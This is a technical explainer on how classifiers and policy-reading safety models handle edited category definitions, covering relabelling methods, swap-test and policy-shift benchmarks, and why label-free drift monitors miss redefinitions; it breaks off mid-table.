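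### Training labels that an edit makes wrong

Replay preserves a model's earlier behavior by training it on old examples, but some of those examples become wrong when someone redefines a category. *Taxonomy Maintenance In The Wild Over Evolving Scholarly Data* (2026) notes that revising a tree of research topics can invalidate earlier training labels. *CAMR* (2026), a replay method for language models, archives records that a newer fact has replaced and doesn't replay them.

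Suppose a bank labels a transaction suspicious if it is above 5,000 or comes from abroad, then lowers the threshold to 3,000. A model trained on the old labels will keep passing domestic payments of 4,000. If the bank updates the model but replays old examples without checking them, the model will relearn the old threshold from some of them. The change in the bank's rule is a definition shift, which differs from the more familiar problem of a category's members changing. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) gives the example of kittens growing into cats, where the old photographs still have the right label.

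Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, presents a method for finding and correcting the labels that an edit makes wrong. If Q is the old definition and Q′ the new one, the affected records are those for which Q(record) ≠ Q′(record). For the bank, they are domestic transactions above 3,000 and up to 5,000:

| Transaction | Old label | New label | Could the edit change it? |
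|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000, domestic | Suspicious | Suspicious | No, it is above both thresholds |
| 4,000, domestic | Not suspicious | Suspicious | Yes |
| 4,000, foreign | Suspicious | Suspicious | No, being foreign is enough |
| 2,000, domestic | Not suspicious | Not suspicious | No, it is below both thresholds |

The simplest way to find the affected records is to apply the new definition to every record. Lamaakal's method tries to avoid this in five steps:

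1. The software breaks both definitions into individual conditions and lists what has changed.
2. It looks up which conditions determined each record's old label, using an index that it maintains for this purpose.
3. It sets aside records whose label provably can't change. If two conditions are joined by "or" and the unchanged one is true, the result stays true. If they are joined by "and" and the unchanged one is false, the result stays false.
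4. It applies the new definition to the remaining records and corrects their labels. If a definition needs human judgement, people label a selection of the unclear cases.
5. It trains the existing model on the corrected records, plus a sample of the unaffected ones to prevent forgetting.

Lamaakal tested this on simulated mobile payments, US census records, network traffic and scientific papers, and averaged the results over five kinds of edit:

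| Method | Accuracy under the new definition | Affected records found | Records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Ordinary replay | 89.2% | 74.6% | 17.5% | 325 s |
| Lamaakal's method | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |

The method got within half a percentage point of full retraining in less than a fifth of the time. The old model scored 82.7%, but its extra errors are probably concentrated in the records the edit was meant to change. In the bank's case, it could be wrong about nearly every domestic payment between 3,000 and 5,000.

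The benchmark is Lamaakal's own, and its edits are artificial rules with exact answers, which suits the method. In theory, step 3 never sets aside a record whose label changes. In the tests, the method missed 5.4% of affected records, compared with 1.6% without step 3, so that step evidently set aside some records whose labels should have changed. About 10.8% of all records were affected, so roughly 6 in every 1,000 kept a wrong label. The system could then have used some of these as examples of what to preserve.

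Lamaakal also tested what happens when an old definition returns after two others. The method reused a saved version of the model and its records, and reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.5% the first time. Full retraining reached only 84.8% when the definition returned, which makes the comparison odd, because relabelling everything should have worked about as well as before.

Full retraining took under 17 minutes here, so many organisations could do that instead. The method would save more where checking a record means searching several databases or asking an expert. It would save less if the definition were a paragraph about harassment, because software can't tell from the wording alone which old posts are affected.

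### Retraining compared with editing a prompt

Editing a prompt or a label list leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting, and there are no old training labels to correct. Such an edit can still change decisions about old categories when the labels compete with one another. But damage from retraining can be harder to trace, because updating shared weights can affect a category unrelated to the change.

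| | Retraining | Editing a prompt or label list |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of the new category | Needed for training | Not needed |
| Old examples | Needed for replay, and an edit can make their labels wrong | Needed only for testing or calibration |
| Main risk to old categories | Forgetting | Competition or interference between labels |
| Undoing the change | Restore the saved weights, losing any later training | Restore the old text |

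Retraining is slow because it needs labelled examples, but a team that has collected examples of a new category can keep some of them back for testing. Examples can also teach a model distinctions that are hard to put into words, such as those between the munitions that Draper's system confused.

A developer can partly combine the two approaches by freezing most of the network and training only the last layers, as Tseng and colleagues did with accents. This limits the damage to old categories but also limits what the model can learn. When Lin and colleagues trained only the last layer, accuracy on the new species was 50.8%, compared with 73.6% when they trained the whole network.

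The test examples can be out of date with either approach. If the bank's test set still labels a domestic payment of 4,000 "not suspicious", a model that correctly follows the new rule will appear to have got worse, and someone may reverse an edit that worked.

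## Does the model apply the new definition or the old meaning of the name?

A model can also ignore an edited definition and still look accurate. Suppose a website redefines "harassment" so that insults aimed at politicians no longer count. A model that keeps using the everyday meaning will still classify most posts correctly, because most harassment has nothing to do with politicians. It will misclassify only the posts the edit was meant to change.

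Definition adherence is the degree to which a model's labels follow the supplied definition rather than the usual meaning of the category's name. It matters most for classifiers that read a policy at run time, because operators control them mainly through the policy's text.

### Classifiers that read a policy

One such classifier is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, which returns its reasoning along with each decision. Anyone can download and modify it, and it comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. Operators can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, depending on how quickly they need an answer.

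The model is based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about how to apply a policy. OpenAI claims that reasoning helps the models generalise to newly written policies. To save time and computing power, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing power in some of its recent launches.

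If an operator copies this arrangement and then widens a policy, the small classifier may screen out the posts that the new wording was meant to catch, because it learned the old categories from examples. Those posts would then never reach the model that reads the policy.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a test in which the model receives several policies at once, and an input counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every policy. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got 46.3% of the inputs right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model. The model OpenAI adapted to make the larger version scored 32.5%, so the special training helped. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

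These numbers understate the model's accuracy on individual policies. If each input came with five policies and the errors were independent, 46% would correspond to about 86% on each policy. But the test doesn't show whether the model was following the policies or relying on what it already knew. A typical hate speech policy mostly matches what any large model has learned about hate speech, so both approaches would usually give the same answer.

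### Tests from political science

Political scientists ran into this problem when they began using language models to label news reports. They define their categories in a codebook, which tells the people labelling the texts what belongs in each category. Two codebooks can define the same word differently, as Halterman and Keith (2024) show in *Codebook LLMs* with the example of "protest". One American project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another codebook excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest will mislabel such gatherings under one of the two definitions.

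Halterman and Keith devised several tests of what a model relies on. In one, they added a note to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to some documents. The model should reject the category only when both the note and the sentence are present. In another, they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". They also reversed or shuffled the entries in the codebook, which shouldn't change any answers.

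The four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and are now old. The two that reached the elephant test did poorly on it, and also did worse with neutral names. All four changed some of their answers when the order changed. One model labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from that category.

Their most direct test, the swap test, reassigns the definitions so that every category name has the wrong one. For example, their codebook on political violence in Pakistan defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, and a violent political demonstration as a crowd that gathers over a political event and becomes violent. Suppose the researchers swap these two definitions, and the model reads a report of a fight between two rival student groups. It will answer "violent political demonstration" if it follows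 the new definitions, and "riot" if it goes by the usual meaning of the name.

### The November 2026 audit

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a larger version of the swap test. They gave the model Mistral-7B 1,000 documents from each of three collections of political texts, under ten different reassignments. The last column gives the score a model would get by picking labels at random, which is a simple calculation and not one of their results.

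| Texts | Categories | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave no valid label | Random choice would follow the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

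The model followed the definitions about as often as it would have by guessing. For the protest reports, whose category names are ordinary words such as "rally" and "march", it kept the original label most of the time. In the other two collections, most of its answers matched neither the definition nor the original label. So an operator whose definition contradicts the category's name may get neither the new behaviour nor the old one.

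A larger model didn't clearly do better. On a smaller sample of 200 documents per collection, Llama-3.3-70B followed the definitions for 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences. Llama-3-8B did so for 28%, 18% and 7%. The larger model also kept the original label more often in all three collections, perhaps because it had learned the usual meanings of the names better.

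The usual way to improve a classifier is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples. Halterman and Keith had raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. To check whether fine-tuning also makes a model follow definitions better, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of the three collections and repeated the swap test.

Accuracy under the normal codebook improved in all six cases. In the swap test, the share of answers that kept the original label also rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Definition adherence rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points, fell in two, and showed no clear change in the other three.

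Fine-tuning a model on last year's decisions may make it harder to change the model's behavior by editing the policy. A company could easily miss this, because the model will score better on last year's rules and the company may conclude that it has become better at reading the policy.

### Updating the examples as well as the definition

Many operators put a few labelled examples in the prompt, often past cases that software has selected for their similarity to the new one. These examples can also preserve an old definition. Mishra and colleagues tested this by swapping the definitions of two categories in each collection, then running Mistral-7B once with the old labels on the examples and once with the labels changed to match the new definitions.

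| Texts | F1 under the new definitions, old labels on the examples | F1 with the examples relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 0.42 | 0.53 |

When they reassigned every definition, not just two, relabelling the examples raised F1 from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70.

The relabelled examples may have helped mostly because the model copied the labels of similar cases, rather than because it read the definitions more carefully. The researchers tried a method that uses no language model and gives each text the most common label among its similar examples. On the violence reports and the manifestos, this method alone achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that examples had brought to Mistral-7B.

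Copying is good enough if the examples are correct and cover the new boundary. In the harassment case, the operator would have to find and relabel every stored example of an insult aimed at a politician. If they edited only the policy, the software would keep retrieving old decisions that contradict it, most often for posts about politicians, because they resemble the old examples.

### Reversing the order of a codebook

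*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on a codebook with finer distinctions. The models had to label what one political actor was doing to another. The right label is "threaten" if an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, "protest" if he carries it out, and "yield" if he ends it, so the words "hunger strike" aren't enough to determine the label.

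Better definitions raised the models' average F1 from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. So the models do use definitions, even though the swap test alone might suggest otherwise.

But the answers were less stable than these averages suggest. When the researchers reversed the order of the entries in the best codebook, without changing their wording, 21.2% of the answers changed. With the shorter codebook, 25.5% changed. Accuracy with the best codebook rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%. Across the 312 texts, about 66 answers changed per model, but the number of correct answers rose by only about two.

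This is another case where an overall figure hides churn. An operator who alphabetizes a policy's categories to make it easier to read would probably not expect to change any decisions, let alone a fifth of them. The reversal test needs no labelled examples, so anyone can run the same texts through both versions and see which answers differ, though this won't tell them which answer is right.

He and colleagues also ran a swap test, and F1 under the new mapping was only 0.06 to 0.19. This is weaker evidence than the November audit because they left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, which made the prompt contradictory. Their test with neutral names had a similar flaw, but its result is more encouraging. F1 was 0.57 and 0.52 with the two codebooks, not very far below the models' accuracy of about 0.61 with the real names. With labelled examples and no definitions,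 it was 0.15. The models evidently could use definitions when the names conveyed little about the categories.

In a related test, Dai and colleagues randomly assigned the Salesforce system's reserved answer symbols to 30 categories ten times. Its average accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 62.7% under the original assignment, so the shuffling during its training evidently worked. But the prompt still gave each category's ordinary name next to its symbol, so the test can't show whether the system would follow a definition that contradicted the name.

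The codebook studies leave two large gaps. None of them ran the swap test on a leading commercial model, and swapped names would be strange in a real policy. Hardly any operator would call a riot an assassination, and a person given such a codebook might reasonably assume it contained a mistake. Operators usually keep a name that roughly fits and change which cases it covers, as in the harassment example. A model could fail the swap test and still handle that kind of edit well.

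### The same image under opposite policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, which tests whether models respond when the boundary between allowed and blocked content moves. The benchmark shows the model each of its 265 images about seven or eight times, under different policies. For example, one policy permits nudity in medical or educational material, while a policy for a family website blocks all nudity. A picture from a medical textbook should pass under the first policy and fail under the second. All but three images have at least one policy that allows them and one that blocks them.

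Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because a model can get many answers right by always giving the same one. The researchers therefore use a paired score. For each image and type of risk, they list every pair of policies that require opposite answers, and count a pair as correct only if the model is right under both. For one image, this works out as:

paired score = (share of allowing policies answered correctly) × (share of blocking policies answered correctly)

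Suppose two policies allow the textbook picture and three block it, which makes six pairs:

| Model's behaviour | Answers right | Accuracy | Pairs right | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks the picture | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Right about one allowing policy and two blocking ones | 3 of 5 | 60% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Right about both allowing policies and two blocking ones | 4 of 5 | 80% | 4 of 6 | 67% |

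The final score is the average over all such groups. If only the choice between allowing and blocking counted, tossing a coin for every answer would score about 25%. These are some of the results, averaged over the two halves of the test:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.4% | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | 52.2% | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8 | 18.8 |
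| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 62.1% | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B), the researchers' own model | 78.1% | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | 90.1 | not measured |

Llama Guard 4 gave nearly the same answer to an image whatever the policy was. This is not very surprising, since its makers built it around a fixed list of hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored lower than a coin toss would, so it must often have given the same answer when the policy changed.

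GuardReasoner-VL hardly responds to the policy, but its F1 was higher than GPT-5.4's, so an operator who chose between the two by F1 would pick GuardReasoner-VL. Even a model that blocks every image gets an F1 of 67 on a test where half the images should be blocked, though its paired score is zero.

A model might read the policy correctly but still answer wrongly because it fails to notice that the picture comes from a textbook, so the scores measure more than whether a model follows the definition. The answer key is also imperfect. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it had a medical context, and a program applied each policy's rules to those facts. Human reviewers found 95% of the sampled items acceptable. People who answered the same questions were right 88% to 90% of the time, so some of the questions are either hard or wrongly marked.

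### Training a model to respond to the policy

PolicyShiftGuard began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with a paired score of 4.8. Song and colleagues first trained it on examples in which they kept changing the order and numbering of the policies, so that it couldn't learn to expect a particular rule in a particular place. They then trained it on pairs consisting of the same image under an allowing policy and a blocking one. The main penalty for a pair was:

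penalty = max(0, m − [score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy − score for "unsafe" under the allowing policy])

The penalty is zero only if the model's score for "unsafe" is at least a margin m higher under the blocking policy. The image is the same in both cases, so the model can reduce the penalty only by responding to the text. When the researchers trained on the same pairs without this penalty, average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9, so more training data was not enough by itself.

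This is good evidence that developers can train even a small model to adhere to the definition it is given. But the researchers designed both the model and the test, and half of the test uses policies of the kind the model saw in its first stage of training. Its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9% on the other half, which uses unfamiliar policies. An operator's newly written policy will usually be unfamiliar too. The model's paired score fell only from 73.8 to 70.4, so it was still responding to the policy text. A smaller version's paired score fell from 79.0 to 50.5.

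PolicyShiftGuard also did better than the model it started from on SafeEditBench, an earlier test by other researchers, with an average score of 61.7 compared with 48.7. To build the test, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, used an image editor to make safe versions of unsafe images, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the images under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss.

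The most permissive policy is the simplest test of whether a model applies a new definition of "unsafe" instead of its old one, because the right answer is always "safe". The safety model QwenGuard-7B gave that answer for only 16% of the images, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 47%. Both did much better under a policy close to ordinary social norms, with F1 scores of 66 and 71. An older version of Llama Guard got 100% under the permissive policy, but apparently by labeling almost everything safe, because it scored zero under three of the other four policies.

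Piao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one policy can make a model worse at applying another. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the fourth policy, its F1 under the fifth and strictest policy fell from 70.3 to 58.4. Reinforcement learning on the fourth policy raised it to 73.6. When they fine-tuned the model on the policy that allows everything, where every training answer was "safe", it learned to call every image safe. The test has only 62 pairs of images, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

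### Policies with many rules

Real policies can run to dozens of rules, many with exceptions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. For each one, the model receives a policy and has to list every rule that the conversation breaks. There are three levels:

1. The policy has about 16 rules, and each can be judged by itself.
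2. The researchers add exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. An exception can excuse something that would otherwise break a rule, and a condition can make a rule stricter.
3. They rewrite the policy in invented terms that it defines itself, with about 33 rules. The model can't rely on the familiar meaning of a word because the words have none.

The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the model listed all the right rules and no others. The models other than gpt-oss-safeguard used their highest reasoning setting.

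| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Again, this scoring is strict. If GPT-5.5's errors were independent, getting 54% of lists correct at the first level would mean judging about 96% of individual rules correctly, and getting 12.9% correct at the third would mean judging about 94% correctly. An operator who only needs to know whether a conversation breaks any rule would see far fewer errors than the table suggests, while one who attaches a different consequence to each rule would see more of those errors.

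The answer key came from a majority vote of AI models. Experts reviewed a sample of it and agreed with over 90%, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the key.

If familiar names were the only obstacle to following the definitions, the third level's invented terms should make the task easier. Scores fell instead, so models also seem to have trouble learning and combining new definitions. Some of the drop is probably because the third level has more rules and longer policies than the second.

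Many of the mistakes came from overlooking context. At the first level, a model might treat something the chatbot quoted or denied as something the chatbot had endorsed. At the second level, a model often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. An operator who adds an exception to a policy should therefore expect the model to apply it to some cases it doesn't cover.

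Splitting up the task can help a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-safeguard-120b about one rule at a time and grouped each rule with the parts of the policy that affected it, its score at the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. With invented terms, it rose from 0.2% to 8.0%. GPT-5.5 improved from 35.3% to 51.5% at the second level but got slightly worse at the other two. This method takes about 29 questions per conversation instead of one, and someone has to work out which exceptions belong with which rule.

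### Do stronger models follow definitions better?

Larger models are generally better at applying the new definition, at least when an edit moves a category's boundary. In PolicyShiftBench, Qwen2.5-VL's paired score rose with model size, from 2.4 at 3 billion parameters to 4.8 at 7 billion, 9.4 at 32 billion and 27.4 at 72 billion.

Reasoning also helps. A newer Qwen model's paired score rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned before answering, but each image then took 13 seconds instead of about a tenth of a second. In SafePyramid, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting made little difference when the rules were separate, but it raised a more lenient matching score by 5.5 points when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and by 14.5 points when they used invented terms. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money might therefore notice no difference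 until they add exceptions, conditions or invented terms to the policy.

Some results don't fit the trend. The 70-billion-weight Llama model did no better overall on the swap test than a much smaller one, and PolicyShiftGuard, with only 7 billion weights, beat every commercial model in its test. How a model learned to use policies may matter as much as its general ability. Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took about one second per image, while Gemini 3 Flash took about six. If the two faster models did little reasoning, their scores may understate what they can do.

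The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all available by June 2026. Stronger models have appeared since and very likely follow edited policies better, though how much better is uncertain. Many operators will keep using small models anyway because a filter has to be fast and cheap.

### When accuracy still looks good after an edit

Suppose the website has a test set of 1,000 posts, and the model has to label each one as harassment or not. Excluding insults aimed at politicians changes the correct label for 40 of them. Before the edit, the model was right 95% of the time for all kinds of post. If it ignores the edit, it will get 912 of the 960 unaffected posts right (95%). It will also get 2 of the other 40 right, because its old wrong labels for those posts are now correct. Its accuracy will be 914 out of 1,000, or 91.4%.

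| | Accuracy, test set relabelled | Accuracy, old labels left in place | Accuracy on the 40 affected posts, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the edit | 91.4% | 95% | 5% |
| Model follows the edit | 95% | 91.4% | 95% |

The operator would see 91.4% and probably put the small drop down to chance or to the new rule being a little harder. With the old labels left in place, as in the bank's test set, the two models would swap places. In general, for a yes-or-no category with accuracy a before the edit, and a share d of posts whose correct answer changes, a model that ignores the edit scores:

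accuracy = (1 − d) × a + d × (1 − a)

If a model still applies the old meaning of a category's name, a smaller edit to the definition leaves its measured accuracy closer to the old accuracy. Careful operators who make small changes will therefore find it hardest to tell from overall accuracy whether a change has worked.

Accuracy on the posts affected by the edit shows which definition the model applies, but a random sample may contain very few of them. A sample of 200 posts would include about eight on average. Before approving an edit, it is better to collect such posts deliberately and run each one under both the old and the new policy. The model's written explanation is a weaker check, because the model may cite the new rule without having used it to reach the decision.

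Renaming the category may also help. The politician rule might work better if the operator called the category "harassment of private individuals", because the name's usual meaning would no longer conflict with the definition. He and colleagues' results with neutral names suggest that models can work from a definition when the name gives them little help. None of these studies tested a name chosen to fit an edited definition, so the operator would still have to test the new name on the posts about politicians.

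## Can monitoring detect that a definition has changed?

Checking a model against new hand-made labels is slow, so operators often rely on charts that don't need labels, such as those tracking the mix of incoming cases, the number of alarms and the model's average confidence. These charts can show that the world has changed. But if somebody edits a definition and the model doesn't follow the edit, its inputs and outputs stay the same, so the charts don't show the change.

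### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its correct label, with p for probabilities before a change and q for probabilities after it.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift, or covariate shift | q(x) ≠ p(x) | q(y given x) = p(y given x) | A shop moves its camera, so its photographs of parcels come out darker |
| Label shift | q(y) ≠ p(y) | q(x given y) = p(x given y) | During an outbreak more patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray |
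| Definition shift | q(y given x) ≠ p(y given x) | q(x) = p(x) | A bank lowers its threshold for a suspicious payment from 5,000 to 3,000 |

Researchers call a change in p(y given x) "concept drift", whatever the cause. Definition shift is concept drift caused by someone editing the definition, and it can happen at the same time as the other kinds of shift.

Label shift can also change what an input implies. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, although nobody has redefined pneumonia. But an epidemic also changes the mix of patients, and that change can show up in a chart of the inputs or of the model's answers.

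### Label shift and an unchanged classifier

Label shift can make a classifier's alarms much less reliable without changing how it treats any particular case. If π is the share of cases that are positive, then:

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

Sensitivity is another name for recall. The table shows a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, for every 10,000 cases:

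| Positive cases | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 94.95% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 94.995% |

As positives become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but they make up a growing share of all alarms. Accuracy rises slightly, so anyone monitoring it would think the system was doing a little better. An operator can cause this without changing a definition, for example by moving a detector of unexploded shells from an old firing range to an ordinary field.

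### Estimating how common a category has become

An operator can often correct for label shift without any new labels. Lipton and colleagues imagine a clinic whose model normally predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, but one week in January predicts it in 5%. The clinic wants to know what share of patients actually have pneumonia.

Their method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true category. The clinic measures it once, on labelled data. After that:

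observed frequencies of the answers = confusion matrix × true frequencies of the categories

The clinic knows the first two and can solve for the third. For the yes-or-no classifier above, if a is the share of cases that set off an alarm:

a = 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π), so π = (a − 0.05) / 0.85

When 10% of cases are positive, alarms make up 13.5% of cases. If alarms fall to 5.85% of cases, the formula gives π = 1%, so the operator knows that positives have become ten times rarer and that only about 15% of alarms are correct.

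After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966 and that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker had revisited it in 2002. Lipton and colleagues' contribution included error bounds and tests on images.

Once the operator has the new frequencies, they can correct the model's probabilities by multiplying each one by the category's new frequency divided by its old one, then rescaling so that they add up to one. For example, if positives fall from 10% of cases to 1%, a case with a 60% probability of being positive drops to 12%.

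The method works even with a biased or fairly inaccurate model, as long as the model's answers differ enough between categories for the equation to have a single solution. It also requires every current category to have appeared in the training data. It assumes that the members of each category look the same as before, because otherwise the old confusion matrix no longer applies. The newer estimator in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) relies on the same assumption. A redefinition breaks this assumption because the category now has members of a kind it didn't have before.

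### A redefinition that changes no chart

Imagine a resale website where 10% of posts are scams. Its model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. The site then widens its definition of a scam to include misleading product descriptions, which are another 5% of posts. The model keeps using the old meaning and flags only a tenth of these. For every 10,000 posts:

| | Old definition | New definition |
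|---|---|---|
| Scams | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Scams the model flags | 900 | 950 |
| Scams the model misses | 100 | 550 |
| False alarms | 450 | 400 |
| Posts flagged in total | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Recall | 90% | 63% |
| Flagged posts that are scams | 67% | 70% |
| Share of scams, estimated from the confusion matrix | 10% | 10% (really 15%) |

After the definition changes, the model still flags the same posts with exactly the same confidence, so no statistic computed only from its inputs and outputs can detect the change.

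Even a supervisor who checks the flagged posts under the new definition would be misled. The share of flagged posts that count as scams goes up, because 50 of the old false alarms now count as correct. The errors are among the posts the model didn't flag, where a random sample of 200 would contain about 13 scams under the new definition, compared with about 2 under the old one.

*Time to Retrain?* (2024) and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) both note that detectors working without labels can't find concept drift when the inputs haven't changed.

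A model that reads its policy from a prompt may change its outputs in response to the edit. If it flagged half of the misleading descriptions, the total number of flagged posts would rise from 1,350 to 1,550, and the scam rate estimated from the confusion matrix would be about 12%. A supervisor who didn't know about the edit would probably conclude that scams had become more common. Even a supervisor who knew about it couldn't tell from the total whether the model was flagging the right posts.

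### What drift detectors find

Drift detectors compare recent inputs or outputs with older ones and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such detectors on small images of digits and objects. They altered some images with noise, rotation and other changes, and in some tests removed members of one category to create label shift.

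The best method overall compared the classifier's old and new probabilities for each category using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised an alarm if any category's result was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Kind of change | Detected with 200 images | Detected with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 83% | 100% |
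| Medium | 42% | 76% |
| Small | 18% | 54% |
| Members of one category removed | 7% | 70% |

Large changes were easy to detect, but detecting label shift could take thousands of images. The detectors also flagged harmless differences. For example, they flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in one were slightly rotated, though this did not noticeably hurt the classifier's performance.

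Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggested a way to tell whether a shift is harmful. A second classifier learns to separate new inputs from old ones, a person labels the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and the operator checks whether the original model gets them right. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every input. It is a good method for input shift, but after a redefinition the new inputs look just like the old ones, so the second classifier cannot choose which ones a person should label.

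Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the same limit on 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. A simple model, trained on the 2008 loans, predicted which borrowers would default. Four monitors watched its inputs, scores, confidence and entropy. Two of them used the population stability index, a common measure in banking:

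PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum has one term for each range of a variable, such as an income bracket. A bracket that grows from 10% to 20% of applicants adds about 0.07. Many companies treat a total above 0.2 as drift, and Solozobov set the alarm at 0.25.

In one scenario, Solozobov left the loan applications unchanged and reversed the recorded outcome for 3% of the 2009 loans, rising to 25% from 2013 onward. No monitor's reading changed in any year. In two other scenarios, Solozobov added identical noise to the applicants' data but reversed outcomes in only one of them, and the readings were the same in both. As Solozobov acknowledges, these results were inevitable because the monitors never receive the outcomes. The scenarios therefore test whether the software works as expected and don't provide independent evidence for the limit.

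Without any tampering, the PSI of the applicants' data was above 0.5 every year from 2009, and all four monitors were in alarm from 2012, because borrowers and lending standards had changed. By 2013 the overall warning was "critical" in every scenario, both without tampering and with a fifth or a quarter of the outcomes wrong. A real lender would probably have retrained its model before then, which would have reduced these alarms. But Solozobov also cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the drift mattered in practice. Operators may start ignoring alarms like these, and a redefinition wouldn't have set one off anyway.

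### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used one called average thresholded confidence. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 old labelled examples right, the operator picks the confidence level that exactly 900 of the 1,000 exceed. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of examples above that level, so if 700 of 1,000 exceed it, the estimate is 70%. Garg and colleagues found its estimates two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods across several kinds of shift.

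On the resale website, the share of posts exceeding the level would be the same before and after the edit. The estimated accuracy would stay at 94.5%, while the real accuracy would fall to 90.5%.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, compared seven published methods using an image classifier that was 94% accurate on 10,000 ordinary photographs. In the first part of the test, the classifier received 95 corrupted versions of the collection, with changes such as added noise. In the second, it received the original photographs, but Sanderink shuffled their correct labels in 95 different ways, which is like an extreme redefinition. Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a batch with high accuracy above one with low accuracy, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

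| Method | Corrupted images | Same images, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
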